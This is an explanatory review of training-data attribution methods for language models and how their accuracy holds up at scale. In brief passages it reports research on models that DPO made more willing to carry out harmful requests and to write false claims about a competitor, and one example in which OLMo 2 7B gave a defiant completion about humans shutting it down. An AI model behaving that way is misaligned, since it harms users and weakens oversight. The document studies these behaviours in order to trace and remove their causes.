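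The strongest warning against extrapolating from small models comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built QualityPajama, a collection of 23 datasets made from one web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a curve for each dataset of the form

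loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The datasets differed in the exponents α and β as well as in A and B. Different exponents mean that the loss falls at different speeds, so a dataset that starts behind can end up ahead.

Suppose one dataset gives a loss of 4.0 at a small scale, and the loss falls by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute, while another dataset starts at 4.3 and falls by 0.3. The first is better until compute has grown a thousandfold, and the second is better after that. Ardalani and colleagues often saw such crossings, and also found that the best mixture of natural and rewritten text changed with compute. They advise developers to test data at or near the scale where they will use it.

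Many of these crossings lie on extrapolated parts of the curves. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, the top of both ranges, would take about 10²² operations. Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, took about 4,000 times as many, and the plots continue far past that. The fitted values of E also vary from 0.05 to 1.35 among filtered versions of the same web crawl. This range is surprisingly wide for such similar text, which suggests that the experiments only weakly constrain the far end of each curve. The study therefore gives good reason to expect reversals, but it doesn't reliably show where they happen.

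Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing datasets by their fitted curves instead of by small experiments, but this may not solve the problem. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none chose corpora better than simply ranking them at one size with the same amount of compute.

Other evidence suggests that training data has similar effects on small and large models. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved checkpoints to plot each model's loss on one dataset against its loss on another. Models trained on the same text fell on the same curve whatever their size, while changing the training text moved the curve. For instance, if a small and a large model trained on the same corpus have the same loss on web text, they should also have about the same loss on science questions.

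This is consistent with the crossings. The training text determines the balance between what a model does well and what it does badly, but the curves Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted don't show how much compute a model needs to reach a given point on them. A corpus can produce the same balance at every model size and still be overtaken by another corpus because models trained on it improve more slowly.

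### Individual documents

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the transfer of attribution scores directly only on image classifiers. Their result described earlier, in which the LDS barely fell from 0.21 as the proxy shrank, came from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller than the target. The training images with the highest and lowest scores were also largely the same across model sizes. For a photograph of a great white shark, other great whites scored high and tiger sharks scored low with models of different sizes.

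Low LDS values make this result hard to interpret. A method that scores 0.21 may detect only the most obvious relationships, such as two photographs of the same species, which models of any size are likely to share. A more accurate method might detect subtler effects that differ between model sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues caution that better methods could behave differently.

Their data selection experiment is more relevant here. They used DsDm, a method that computes attribution scores on a proxy model and selects the training examples that should most improve performance on a target task. The proxies had 125 million to 760 million parameters, the final model had 760 million, and the target tasks were SQuAD and LAMBADA. Every proxy selected data that worked much better than a random sample, but the benefit began to shrink once training the proxy took only a quarter of the compute used to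 train the final model, which means a proxy about half its size.

That gap is much smaller than the 175-fold one across which losses stayed highly correlated. The two experiments measure different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they fit what we would expect if whole sources affect small and large models in closely similar ways and individual examples within those sources do so less consistently.

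Small and large models can also benefit from opposite kinds of example. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, fine-tuned five models on solutions to mathematics problems. Two larger models wrote solutions to each problem. The researchers trained each smaller model, or student, either on the solutions it already found most probable or on those it found least probable. After one pass through the data, the probable solutions gave better results on nearly all of ten benchmarks at every size. After five passes, the larger students had mostly switched:

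| Student | Probable solutions better | Improbable solutions better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 |

The smallest student models tended to repeat themselves after training on improbable solutions. In one example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model copied the question and then repeated a wrong answer, while the 7-billion-parameter model finished the reasoning correctly.

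Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple linear classifier that learns from a teacher. If the student starts with parameters w₀ and the teacher has parameters w*, training takes the student to

w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

where P keeps only the part of the gap that the data reveal and the student is able to represent. An example that teaches something outside that part has no effect on a small student, but can change a larger one. If language models behave in a similar way, attribution on a small proxy would give such an example a score near zero, even if it mattered a great deal to the large model.

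The experiment is only indirect evidence of this. Each student had its own set of probable and improbable solutions, so the models did not all train on the same two datasets. The students also came from two generations of Qwen models, and one was a specialist mathematics model, so size was not the only difference. Some benchmarks are tiny, such as AIME, a mathematics competition where a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

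The experiment also tests which data a model should learn from next, while attribution identifies the data it has already learned from. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two can differ even for one model. Text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it, and other text may become useful only later. A proxy could therefore correctly identify the documents that shaped a large model and still choose poor data for its next stage of training.

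### Individual tokens

The best evidence for transfer at the finest level concerns toxic language. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first used EK-FAC to find the documents that most influenced the toxic outputs of a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. They then removed those documents and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

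Scale can't explain this failure, since the same small model both computed the scores and underwent the retraining. A long document may contain only a few toxic words, and many high-scoring documents were full of common words that have nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues made three changes:

1. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless outputs from its influence on toxic ones, so that words such as "the" would largely cancel out.
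2. They scored tokens separately and selected those in the top 1%, together with their immediate neighbours. They started with the documents that had the most high-scoring tokens and stopped at 2% of the training text.
3. They trained a new model with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens.

Toxicity here is the highest score that an automatic classifier gave to any of 25 generated continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.585 to 0.118.

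They then used each of four models, from 160 million to about 1 billion parameters, as a proxy to select tokens for the others. Switching proxies changed the toxicity figure by at most 0.044, and larger proxies were not consistently better. In several cases, the 160-million-parameter model worked about as well as the largest one, which came from a different model family. Scoring a billion tokens on one processor took 145 hours with the largest model and 7.5 hours with the smallest after some further speed-ups.

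The penalty makes it harder to say how accurate the transferred scores were. Attribution estimates what would happen if the selected text were absent, and the closest test is to skip those tokens during training. In a 410-million-parameter model, skipping them lowered toxicity from 0.57 to 0.30, while penalizing them lowered it to 0.14. The comparison between proxies used the penalty, which might work well even with a rough selection. Toxicity may also be an unusually easy case, because a model of any size can recognize insults and swear words.

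Matlin and colleagues also point out that the large models trained on the same billion tokens that the small model had scored, so the experiment does not show that whatever the small model detected would help find harmful text in a new corpus. It also leaves open whether the method would beat a classifier that labels toxic tokens directly and needs little compute, once the compute used to calculate influence is counted.

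## What has been checked directly on models with billions of parameters?

Researchers have run attribution methods on language models of up to 52 billion parameters, but they have rarely tested the resulting scores at that size by changing the training data. Some have removed data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, but only in the later stages of training. For pretraining, where a model learns most of what it knows, checks on large models rely on substitutes for retraining.

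### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models this large. They studied four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, but measured accuracy only on the smallest. For five queries, they compared EK-FAC's scores for 500 training passages with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the substitute for retraining that stays close to the finished model. Even the PBRF is hard to compute for a language model, so they approximated it with many extra optimization steps, and the reference values therefore contained some error.

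They also ran the comparison with the plain product of gradients, which ignores curvature, and with LiSSA, an older procedure that divides by the curvature through many small corrections. For example, in one dimension, with a curvature of 4, a gradient of 1 and a step size of 0.1, LiSSA starts with r = 1 and repeatedly replaces r with 1 + (1 − 0.1 × 4)r. The values 1, 1.6, 1.96 and so on approach 2.5, and multiplying 2.5 by the step size gives 0.25, which is the gradient divided by the curvature. If the curvature is only 0.04, getting within 5% of the answer takes about 750 repetitions. LiSSA must repeat this process for every query, while EK-FAC approximates the curvature once and reuses the result.

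At 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as those of LiSSA, a much slower approximation, and both did better than the plain product of gradients. Grosse and colleagues then applied EK-FAC to the larger models without repeating the check, and interpreted the results by reading the highest-scoring passages.

Influence scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 means that adding one more copy of a passage should raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 0.1, making the completion about 10% more probable. That change is probably too small to detect by deleting one passage and retraining.

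Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to an AI assistant larger than all four models, because the influential passages varied a lot with model size. Many of their queries came from conversations with this assistant, which had been fine-tuned. Their analysis therefore concerned which pretraining text could have made the assistant's responses possible, rather than why it gave them. They used the parameters of only one type of layer and searched only part of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some passages with even higher scores.

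### TrackStar at 8 billion parameters

Chang and colleagues designed TrackStar to search an entire pretraining corpus. It turns the gradient of each text into a much shorter list of numbers:

1. Divide each component of the gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer already tracks during training. This stops a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this is about 120,000 times fewer numbers than the full gradient has.
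3. Correct for curvature, using a matrix that mixes statistics from the training text with statistics from the queries.
4. Scale the list to length 1.

The influence score is the product of the query's list and the passage's list, which now depends only on how similar their directions are.

The first step, dividing each gradient component by its typical size, can change which passage looks more influential. Suppose one component is typically around 100 and another around 1. The query's gradient is (100, 2), passage A's is (100, −2), and passage B's is (50, 2). The dot products with the query's gradient are 9,996 for A and 5,004 for B, so A looks more influential. Dividing by the typical sizes gives (1, 2) for the query, (1, −2) for A and (0.5, 2) for B. The dot products become −3 for A and 4.5 for B, so B now looks more influential. After the gradients are scaled to length 1, A scores −0.6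 and B about 0.98.

The third step adapts the curvature correction to the task. Queries that ask for a country share wording such as "is located in the following country", so they also share large gradient components. When Chang and colleagues used statistics from the training text alone, many top-ranked passages mostly matched this template. Adding statistics from the queries shrinks about 1,000 of the 65,536 components, so details specific to Carleton College count for more. The drawback is that a passage's score for one query now depends on which other queries the researcher includes.

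A drawback of scaling to length 1 is that two passages whose gradients point in the same direction get the same score, even if one would change the model much more than the other. TrackStar's scores are therefore better suited to ranking passages than to estimating the size of their effects. This may have contributed to its low linear datamodeling score (LDS) on GPT-2, since computing the LDS involves adding up scores, though Quirke and colleagues point to the compression.

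Chang and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through C4, which has 160 billion tokens. They used thousands of queries, while earlier studies of models this large had used fewer than 100. In one test, they searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, of which only 2.5 on average stated each fact. In another, they searched all of C4 and used a separate language model to classify whether a passage supported the fact. When they checked a sample by hand, they found that this model had misclassified 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

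On the 8-billion-parameter model, TrackStar beat earlier gradient-based methods at finding sentences that state a fact. It also beat them in the tail-patch test, which measures the effect of one extra training step. In that test, the sentences TRAK ranked highest made the correct answer less probable on average.

BM25 can lead in retrieval while TrackStar leads in the tail-patch test because the two tests measure different things. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, so it readily finds a sentence that names both Carleton College and the USA. But one more training step on that sentence may barely raise the probability of "USA", for instance if most of the gradient comes from other words. TrackStar ranks passages by how closely their gradients align with the query's. Many of the passages it found do not state the fact but strengthen the model's general expectations about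 common names or the kind of answer a question needs.

The tail-patch test also favours gradient-based methods by design. For a small step, the change in the answer's log-probability is roughly the learning rate times the product of the two gradients, after the optimizer's rescaling. TrackStar ranks passages by a modified version of that product. Its success is good evidence that the useful part of the product survives heavy compression at 8 billion parameters, which was uncertain because TRAK's version failed. But the test measures the effect of only one training step, so it gives little evidence about what would happen if passages were removed and the model retrained. In the Wikipedia test, some of the candidate sentences may not have been in the training corpus, so they could teach the model the answer without having been the reason it gave that answer.

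### LoGra, parameter weighting and Bayesian influence functions

LoGra, a compression method from 2024, reduces the work needed for each gradient. In a linear layer, each token's gradient is a table formed by multiplying a list of inputs by a list of output gradients. LoGra compresses the two lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full table. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table has 16.8 million entries. Compressing each list to 64 numbers reduces the table to 4,096 entries. TrackStar also compresses the lists before multiplying them.

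LoGra has been run on Meta's Llama 3 8B, but Chang and colleagues point out that the LoGra study searched only a small subset of a pretraining corpus and evaluated few queries. The 2025 parameter-weighting method, which learns how much different parameters should count when comparing gradients, has also been run on Llama 3 8B. Its retraining test for language modelling used WikiText-103, which is far too small to pretrain a model of that size. Both methods can therefore run on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the evidence about whether they predict the behaviour of retrained models comes from other experiments.

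Researchers have run Bayesian influence functions, which avoid the Hessian, on a model with about 3 billion parameters. The method samples many slightly altered copies of the finished model, favouring those that still have a low training loss, and measures whether the loss on a passage and the probability of the query's answer vary together. If "USA" tends to be more probable in copies with a lower loss on the passage, the passage gets a positive influence. When the loss surface is a simple bowl, the covariance of the sampled parameters is proportional to the inverse Hessian, so the method gives the ordinary influence function up to a constant. On more complicated surfaces, it can capture effects that the Hessian misses. The method replaces errors in approximating the Hessian with errors from sampling a space of billions of dimensions, and only experiments that change the training data would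 show which errors are smaller.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

In the invented-facts test from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which used a 4-billion-parameter model, TRAK and EK-FAC were the only gradient-based methods that did reasonably well in their standard form. The other standard gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, LoGra and SOURCE, each found less than 35% of the true source documents when the facts were invented functions that always return the same value. In a second task, the model learned rules for sorting objects by their properties, and no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the source documents.

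This result casts doubt on whether attribution methods keep the same ranking across settings. TrackStar clearly beat TRAK on Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, but it did far worse than TRAK here when each invented fact had only one source document. Both models have billions of parameters, so model size is unlikely to be the main reason for the reversal. The studies also differed in training and data. Chang and colleagues used pretraining and millions of candidate sentences, while this study fine-tuned a small set of added parameters on a few thousand documents at most.

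The changes described earlier to the loss and to how methods combine token scores raised TrackStar's recall by an average of 35 percentage points. A low score on a large model can therefore result from a choice in the method rather than from scale. The test covers only single-token answers. It also counts a document as a source if the document states the fact, without checking whether removing the document changes the answer.

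### Removing data from later training stages

Quirke and colleagues ran the strongest test of MAGIC on a large model. They started with Deep Ignorance 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered dangerous biological knowledge out of its training data. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, 85% from a dataset related to hazardous knowledge and 15% from ordinary training text. They then used MAGIC to calculate how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on multiple-choice biosecurity questions.

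To check the scores, they removed the 10% of tokens with the highest influence and repeated the fine-tuning. The loss on the biosecurity questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. If the loss is on the usual natural-log scale, the probability of the correct answer fell by roughly 6%. The gap is encouraging because most of the text came from the hazardous dataset, so recognizing that dataset would not have been enough to pick out the most important tenth of the tokens.

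The test covers only the top of the ranking, and it measures performance on a whole set of questions rather than one output. It also does not compare MAGIC with a method that needs less compute, such as a classifier that picks out technical biology terms, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required MAGIC.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compares methods in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). Its researchers looked at OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and a training stage called direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the accepted one to the rejected one. They noticed that DPO had made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, the model refused the same requests.

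To find the cause of the harmful answers, the researchers measured how the model's internal activations differed between harmful answers and refusals. They ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that pattern. They also ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient-based method, and with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. For each ranking, they removed the top pairs and reran the whole DPO stage. Removing the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by the activation method, about 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the top 30,000 from either of the other rankings.

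When they removed the least data, however, the gradient-based method and the language-model judge did better. The best method therefore depended on how much data they removed, even for one model and one behaviour.

Two other changes reduced harmful answers more than removing the top pairs did. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, and removing all answers from four of the 20 models that had written the training data reduced them by 84%. These figures are less useful as measures of attribution accuracy. A swapped pair teaches the model to refuse, so swapping can have a larger effect than removing the pair. Matlin and colleagues note that an estimate of one kind of change's effect does not justify conclusions about another kind.

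### Why fine-tuning results do not settle pretraining

Attribution is easier for fine-tuning than for pretraining. At the batch size that Quirke and colleagues used, 130 million tokens take about 1,000 training steps. Their model starts from a fixed set of trained parameters, and most of its parameters stay frozen because they used LoRA. These conditions limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, and influence functions are most reliable for small changes. Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model processed about 2,500 times as many tokens and began from random parameters.

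During pretraining, a model also has to develop the internal mechanisms that fine-tuning later adjusts. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) or a reorganization of the model's representations. If a passage mattered because it helped such a circuit form early in training, a calculation based on the finished model could give it a low score. MAGIC could in principle trace that effect, but each query would take several times as much computation as the pretraining run.

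Pretraining and DPO can also contribute different things to the same answer. DPO made OLMo 2 more likely to write false information about a competitor, but the model presumably learned to write persuasively during pretraining. Goodfire's tests can identify the preference pairs that caused this change, but they don't score the text from which the model learned to write persuasively.

### Has anyone retrained a larger model from scratch?

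No published study appears to clearly test attribution scores for pretraining by removing data and retraining a model with more than 1 billion parameters. The closest candidate is *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), which learns a small adjustment to the finished model's activations for each of 1,000 random subsets of the training data. Each adjustment makes the model better at predicting its subset while leaving other predictions mostly unchanged. STRIDE then applies each adjustment to a query and looks for a small set of training examples that would explain which adjustments helped.

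They report an LDS for pretraining at four model sizes. GTE, included here for comparison, measures the similarity of texts without using the model.

| Method | 286 million | 537 million | 897 million | 1.38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| GTE | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that accuracy stays low and about the same across a nearly fivefold range of model sizes. At the largest size, LoGra did slightly worse than a method that doesn't use the model.

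However, it is unclear whether Dagli and colleagues tested the methods against models that were actually retrained. They used 256 subsets at each model size, each containing 30% of the data, but they do not describe how they trained 256 models. At the largest size, that training would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or 11 months on a single processor at the speed assumed earlier for GPT-2. They report using one machine with a single processor, and they describe a separate set of small image and tabular models as the setting where direct checks were feasible. They also report a score for LoGra at 1.38 billion parameters, but state that it could not run to completion at that size.

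Their tail-patch results are also weak. The differences between training on STRIDE's top examples and training on random ones were tiny and changed sign between model sizes. They treat negative values as a success, but by their own formula, a negative value means that STRIDE's examples raised the query's log-probability less than random examples did.

For larger models, Dagli and colleagues offer only qualitative examples. In one, OLMo 2 7B gave a defiant completion to a sentence about humans trying to shut it down, and STRIDE traced that completion to advice for contractors during a US government shutdown. Readers can't tell from the passage whether the model really made such a crude association between words or the attribution is wrong.

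In their work on toxic language, Coalson and colleagues trained larger models from scratch, including one with 2.8 billion parameters. But they penalized the selected tokens in these models instead of removing them, and their removal tests used smaller models. The training set was also very small for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. With four passes through one billion tokens, training used about 1.4 tokens per parameter, while researchers often use about twenty.

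Other recent work has stayed with small models or substitutes because large-scale tests take so much compute. *GRASP* (2026) tests a new method for pretraining data on models with 50 million parameters. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removes the top-ranked examples and retrains from scratch in one test, but describes such retraining as intractable in most practical settings. The lack of large-scale tests matters because existing evidence gives little reason to assume the methods would pass them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data.

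Matlin and colleagues suggest continuing pretraining from saved checkpoints with different data, which would take less compute than repeating the whole run. This test would show how a document's effect changes over the course of training, but it would miss anything the document contributed before the checkpoint.

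## Do the mathematical approximations get worse as models grow?

Some of the errors in influence functions probably grow with model size and others probably shrink, but nobody has measured the total for a large language model. Depth is the main concern, because attribution became less accurate in experiments on tiny networks as researchers added layers. Gradient compression looks less worrying, because its error doesn't depend directly on the number of parameters.

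### What influence functions assume

The derivation of the influence formula makes three assumptions, and language models can violate all of them:

- Training has converged. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the parameters move only if the data change. Developers stop training language models earlier than this, and more training would move the parameters even on the same data.
- The curvature is positive in every direction. The formula divides by the curvature, so it has no answer where the loss is flat. Where the curvature is negative, it gives a shift with the wrong sign. As Sindlinger and colleagues point out, the loss surfaces of neural networks often have both kinds of direction.
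- The change in the training data is small. The formula extends a straight line from the finished model, and the true path may bend.

Flat directions can make the formula unusable, so researchers usually add a constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. This also changes the computed influence. In the earlier example, directions with curvatures of 10 and 0.1 contributed 0.1 and 10 to the influence. Damping of 0.1 barely changes the steep direction's contribution (1/10.1) but halves the flat direction's, from 10 to 5.

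### Where the gap to retraining comes from

Two years before SOURCE, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. Retraining starts from random parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the finished model. A neural network has many good solutions, and the two starting points can lead to different ones.
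2. The proximity gap. Damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the finished model, so the estimated change is smaller than it would otherwise be.
3. The non-convergence gap. If training stopped early, training again also improves the model on the rest of the data, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
4. Linearization error. The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
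5. Solver error. The calculation of the inverse curvature is itself approximate.

"If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?" measured each part of the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining by removing one random training example at a time, 20 times per network. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were the largest, while linearization and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The three large gaps arise because influence functions estimate the effect of small adjustments to the finished model, rather than the effect of retraining it. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) precisely defines the effect they estimate.

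On a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlations between influence estimates and measured effects were 0.01 for retraining from scratch, 0.35 for retraining from the finished model, and 0.99 for the PBRF. For a 20-layer image classifier, they were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. With only 20 removed examples, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from chance, and only the PBRF correlations exceed that level. The low figures for retraining therefore don't show how weak the true relationship is.

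The study's only language models were two-layer transformers, and they had the largest non-convergence gap. In a separate test on digit classifiers, the gap shrank with longer training, so it may depend more on training length than on the number of parameters.

Linearization error fell as the researchers widened the digit classifier, because wide networks behave more linearly. The error rose sharply when they removed more of the data. Linearization error may therefore be small when one passage is removed from a frontier model's corpus, which is a tiny change, but it may be larger when all the text on a subject is removed.

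The proximity gap depends on the damping constant, which the researcher chooses. If a larger model has a greater share of directions with curvature below that constant, the same constant will suppress more of the true effect. The warm-start gap is the hardest to assess at scale because measuring it requires retraining from scratch.

The small solver error may not carry over to large language models. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, the slow iterative procedure, on small networks. For large language models, researchers usually replace LiSSA with EK-FAC, which makes several further approximations.

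### How EK-FAC works

Sun and Valaee (2026) explain in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* that exact calculations with the inverse Hessian are practical only for fairly small models, and that approximating them adds error to an estimate that is already approximate. Their solution uses a matrix whose size depends on the number of training examples times the number of outputs, rather than the number of parameters. This doesn't help with pretraining. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible outputs for each token, so 2.5 billion training tokens would give the matrix more than 10¹⁴ rows, far more than the model has parameters.

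Iterative methods are also too slow. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, found that LiSSA and a similar method gave no usable estimates in a practical amount of time. They used EK-FAC instead, which has five steps:

1. Replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian combines the curvature of the loss as the model's outputs change with the curvature of the outputs as the parameters change. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first, so its curvature is never negative.
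2. Keep one block of the matrix for each layer, and set all the interactions between layers to zero.
3. Approximate each block with two small factors. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs. One factor records how the inputs vary together, and the other how the output gradients vary together. The approximate block multiplies every entry of one factor by every entry of the other, an operation called a Kronecker product.
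4. Correct the eigenvalues. The two factors define a set of directions and a curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. K-FAC skips this step.
5. Add damping to each corrected curvature and invert it.

A layer with a single weight shows how the third step can distort the curvature. Suppose two tokens are equally common, and the layer's input and output gradient are both 2 for one token and both 0 for the other. The weight's gradient is the product of the two, so its square is 16 for the first token and 0 for the second, and the true curvature is the average, 8. K-FAC instead averages the squared inputs and the squared output gradients separately, gets 2 for each, and multiplies them to get 4. Halving the curvature doubles the estimated influence.

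The fourth step restores the correct value of 8. In a larger layer, this step corrects the curvature along each direction but can't correct the directions.

### Why the compression ratio is not the error

EK-FAC's two factors take far less space than the exact block they approximate. A 768 × 768 layer, a size found in GPT-2, has 590,000 weights. Its exact block has 3.5 × 10¹¹ entries, while the two factors have 1.2 million in total. An 8,192 × 8,192 layer has 67 million weights, with 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries in the exact block and 134 million in the factors. At two bytes per entry, that exact block would take 9 petabytes and the factors 268 megabytes.

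The exact block is about 295,000 times as large as the factors in the smaller layer, and 34 million times as large in the bigger one. The larger ratio doesn't mean that the approximation is worse, because the two factors would reproduce the exact block at any size if a layer's inputs were independent of its output gradients. The error depends on how strongly the inputs and gradients are related in a real model, and on whether that relationship affects the ranking of training examples.

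Some of the approximations could even improve with scale. The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out one part of the Hessian, which is the product of the model's prediction errors and the curvature of its outputs. No model can predict every token of ordinary text perfectly, but the errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token. Better language models should come closer to this.

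There is also a theoretical argument for treating layers separately. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the interactions between blocks become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows. A language model has one possible output for every token in its vocabulary. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before training.

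### Measuring each approximation

Hong and colleagues also tested the approximations on networks small enough to calculate the exact Hessian. They trained classifiers on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times per setting to measure the LDS. More accurate curvature estimates generally gave more accurate attribution. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by an approximation that treats each layer separately, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

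Accuracy fell for every method as the networks got deeper, while width made little difference. The table divides the total loss of LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC into the share from each approximation:

| Approximation | Depth 1 | Depth 4 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton matrix | 12% | 40% | 19% |
| Separate layers | 9% | 25% | 26% |
| Two factors, corrected eigenvalues | 34% | 12% | 30% |
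| No eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 46% | 24% | 24% |

The share from treating layers separately roughly tripled between depth 1 and depth 8, and the interactions between layers became much stronger. Large language models have dozens of layers, so these results are a good reason to suspect that EK-FAC loses accuracy at scale. But Hong and colleagues tested no transformers, and their deepest network had only about 3,000 parameters. They warn that the LDS values and the ranking of the methods may not transfer to larger models.

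The experiment also shows that the size of a numerical error is a poor guide to how much it lowers LDS. After ten passes through the data, the Gauss-Newton step caused 3.5% of the curvature error but 72% of the drop in LDS. After 1,000 passes, it caused 5% of the drop. This is another reason not to judge EK-FAC by how many entries it leaves out.

The eigenvalue correction helped a lot in these small networks, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it didn't clearly improve attribution in their GPT-2 models, so they used K-FAC. The two results don't contradict each other, because Sindlinger and colleagues measured precision instead of the LDS and compressed the gradients first. But the results do suggest that how much a correction helps can change between a tiny classifier and even a small language model.

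On fine-tuned GPT-2, EK-FAC scores about 0.26 and MAGIC scores 0.98, so EK-FAC's approximations and assumptions together already lose much of the accuracy on a small model. We can't tell from the PBRF check at 810 million parameters whether this loss grows with model size, because the check leaves out the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps.

### Compressing the gradients

Gradients are also too large to store for a whole corpus. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient of one training example takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. TrackStar uses a random projection, which combines these numbers at random into 65,536 new ones. The full gradient has about 1,900 times as many numbers as this for the smallest GPT-2, and about 24 million times as many for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters.

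As with EK-FAC, the ratio doesn't determine the error. By a result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projection preserves the distances between n vectors to within a fraction ε if the compressed size is at least a constant times

log(n) / ε²

The error bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For a fixed compressed size, increasing the number of passages from one million to the 365 million in C4 raises the bound by only about 20%.

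Model size could still matter indirectly, because compression would do more harm in larger models if their relevant passages had gradients less similar to the query's. An ordinary random projection to 65,536 numbers typically changes the cosine similarity of two unrelated gradients by about 1/√65,536, or 0.004. Among 365 million passages, the largest chance errors would be around 0.025. A relevant passage with a true similarity of 0.1 would still stand out, but one with a similarity of 0.01 might not.

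The lemma also covers distances between gradients, while most influence functions divide by curvature. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by curvature makes compression harder. Without damping, the compressed size must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix (the number of independent directions with some curvature) to guarantee accurate scores for all training gradients. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples. For C4, that would be hundreds of millions, far above 65,536.

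Damping reduces the requirement to what Hu and colleagues call the effective dimension. If cᵢ is the curvature in direction i and λ is the damping, it equals

Σ cᵢ / (cᵢ + λ)

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 10, another has 1, and a thousand more have 0.001 each. With damping of 0.1, the first two contribute 0.99 and 0.91, and the thousand together contribute 9.9, so the effective dimension is about 12, compared with a rank of 1,002. The compressed size must then be proportional to 12/ε². A larger model or corpus makes compression harder if it adds many directions with curvature well above the damping.

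Compressing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, as TrackStar and LoGra do, gives a weaker guarantee of accuracy than ordinary random projection. Halving the guaranteed error requires about sixteen times as many numbers in the compressed gradient, rather than four times as many. When a query differs from all the training data, parts of its gradient may have no effect on the uncompressed score, but compression can mix them with the rest and falsely add influence to the score.

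Hu and colleagues tested their theory on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples. Compression error fell as predicted, but the damping that minimized it didn't give the best LDS. Heavy damping makes gradients easier to compress partly by removing curvature information that helps predict the results of retraining. So compressed scores can closely match the uncompressed ones and still predict those results poorly.

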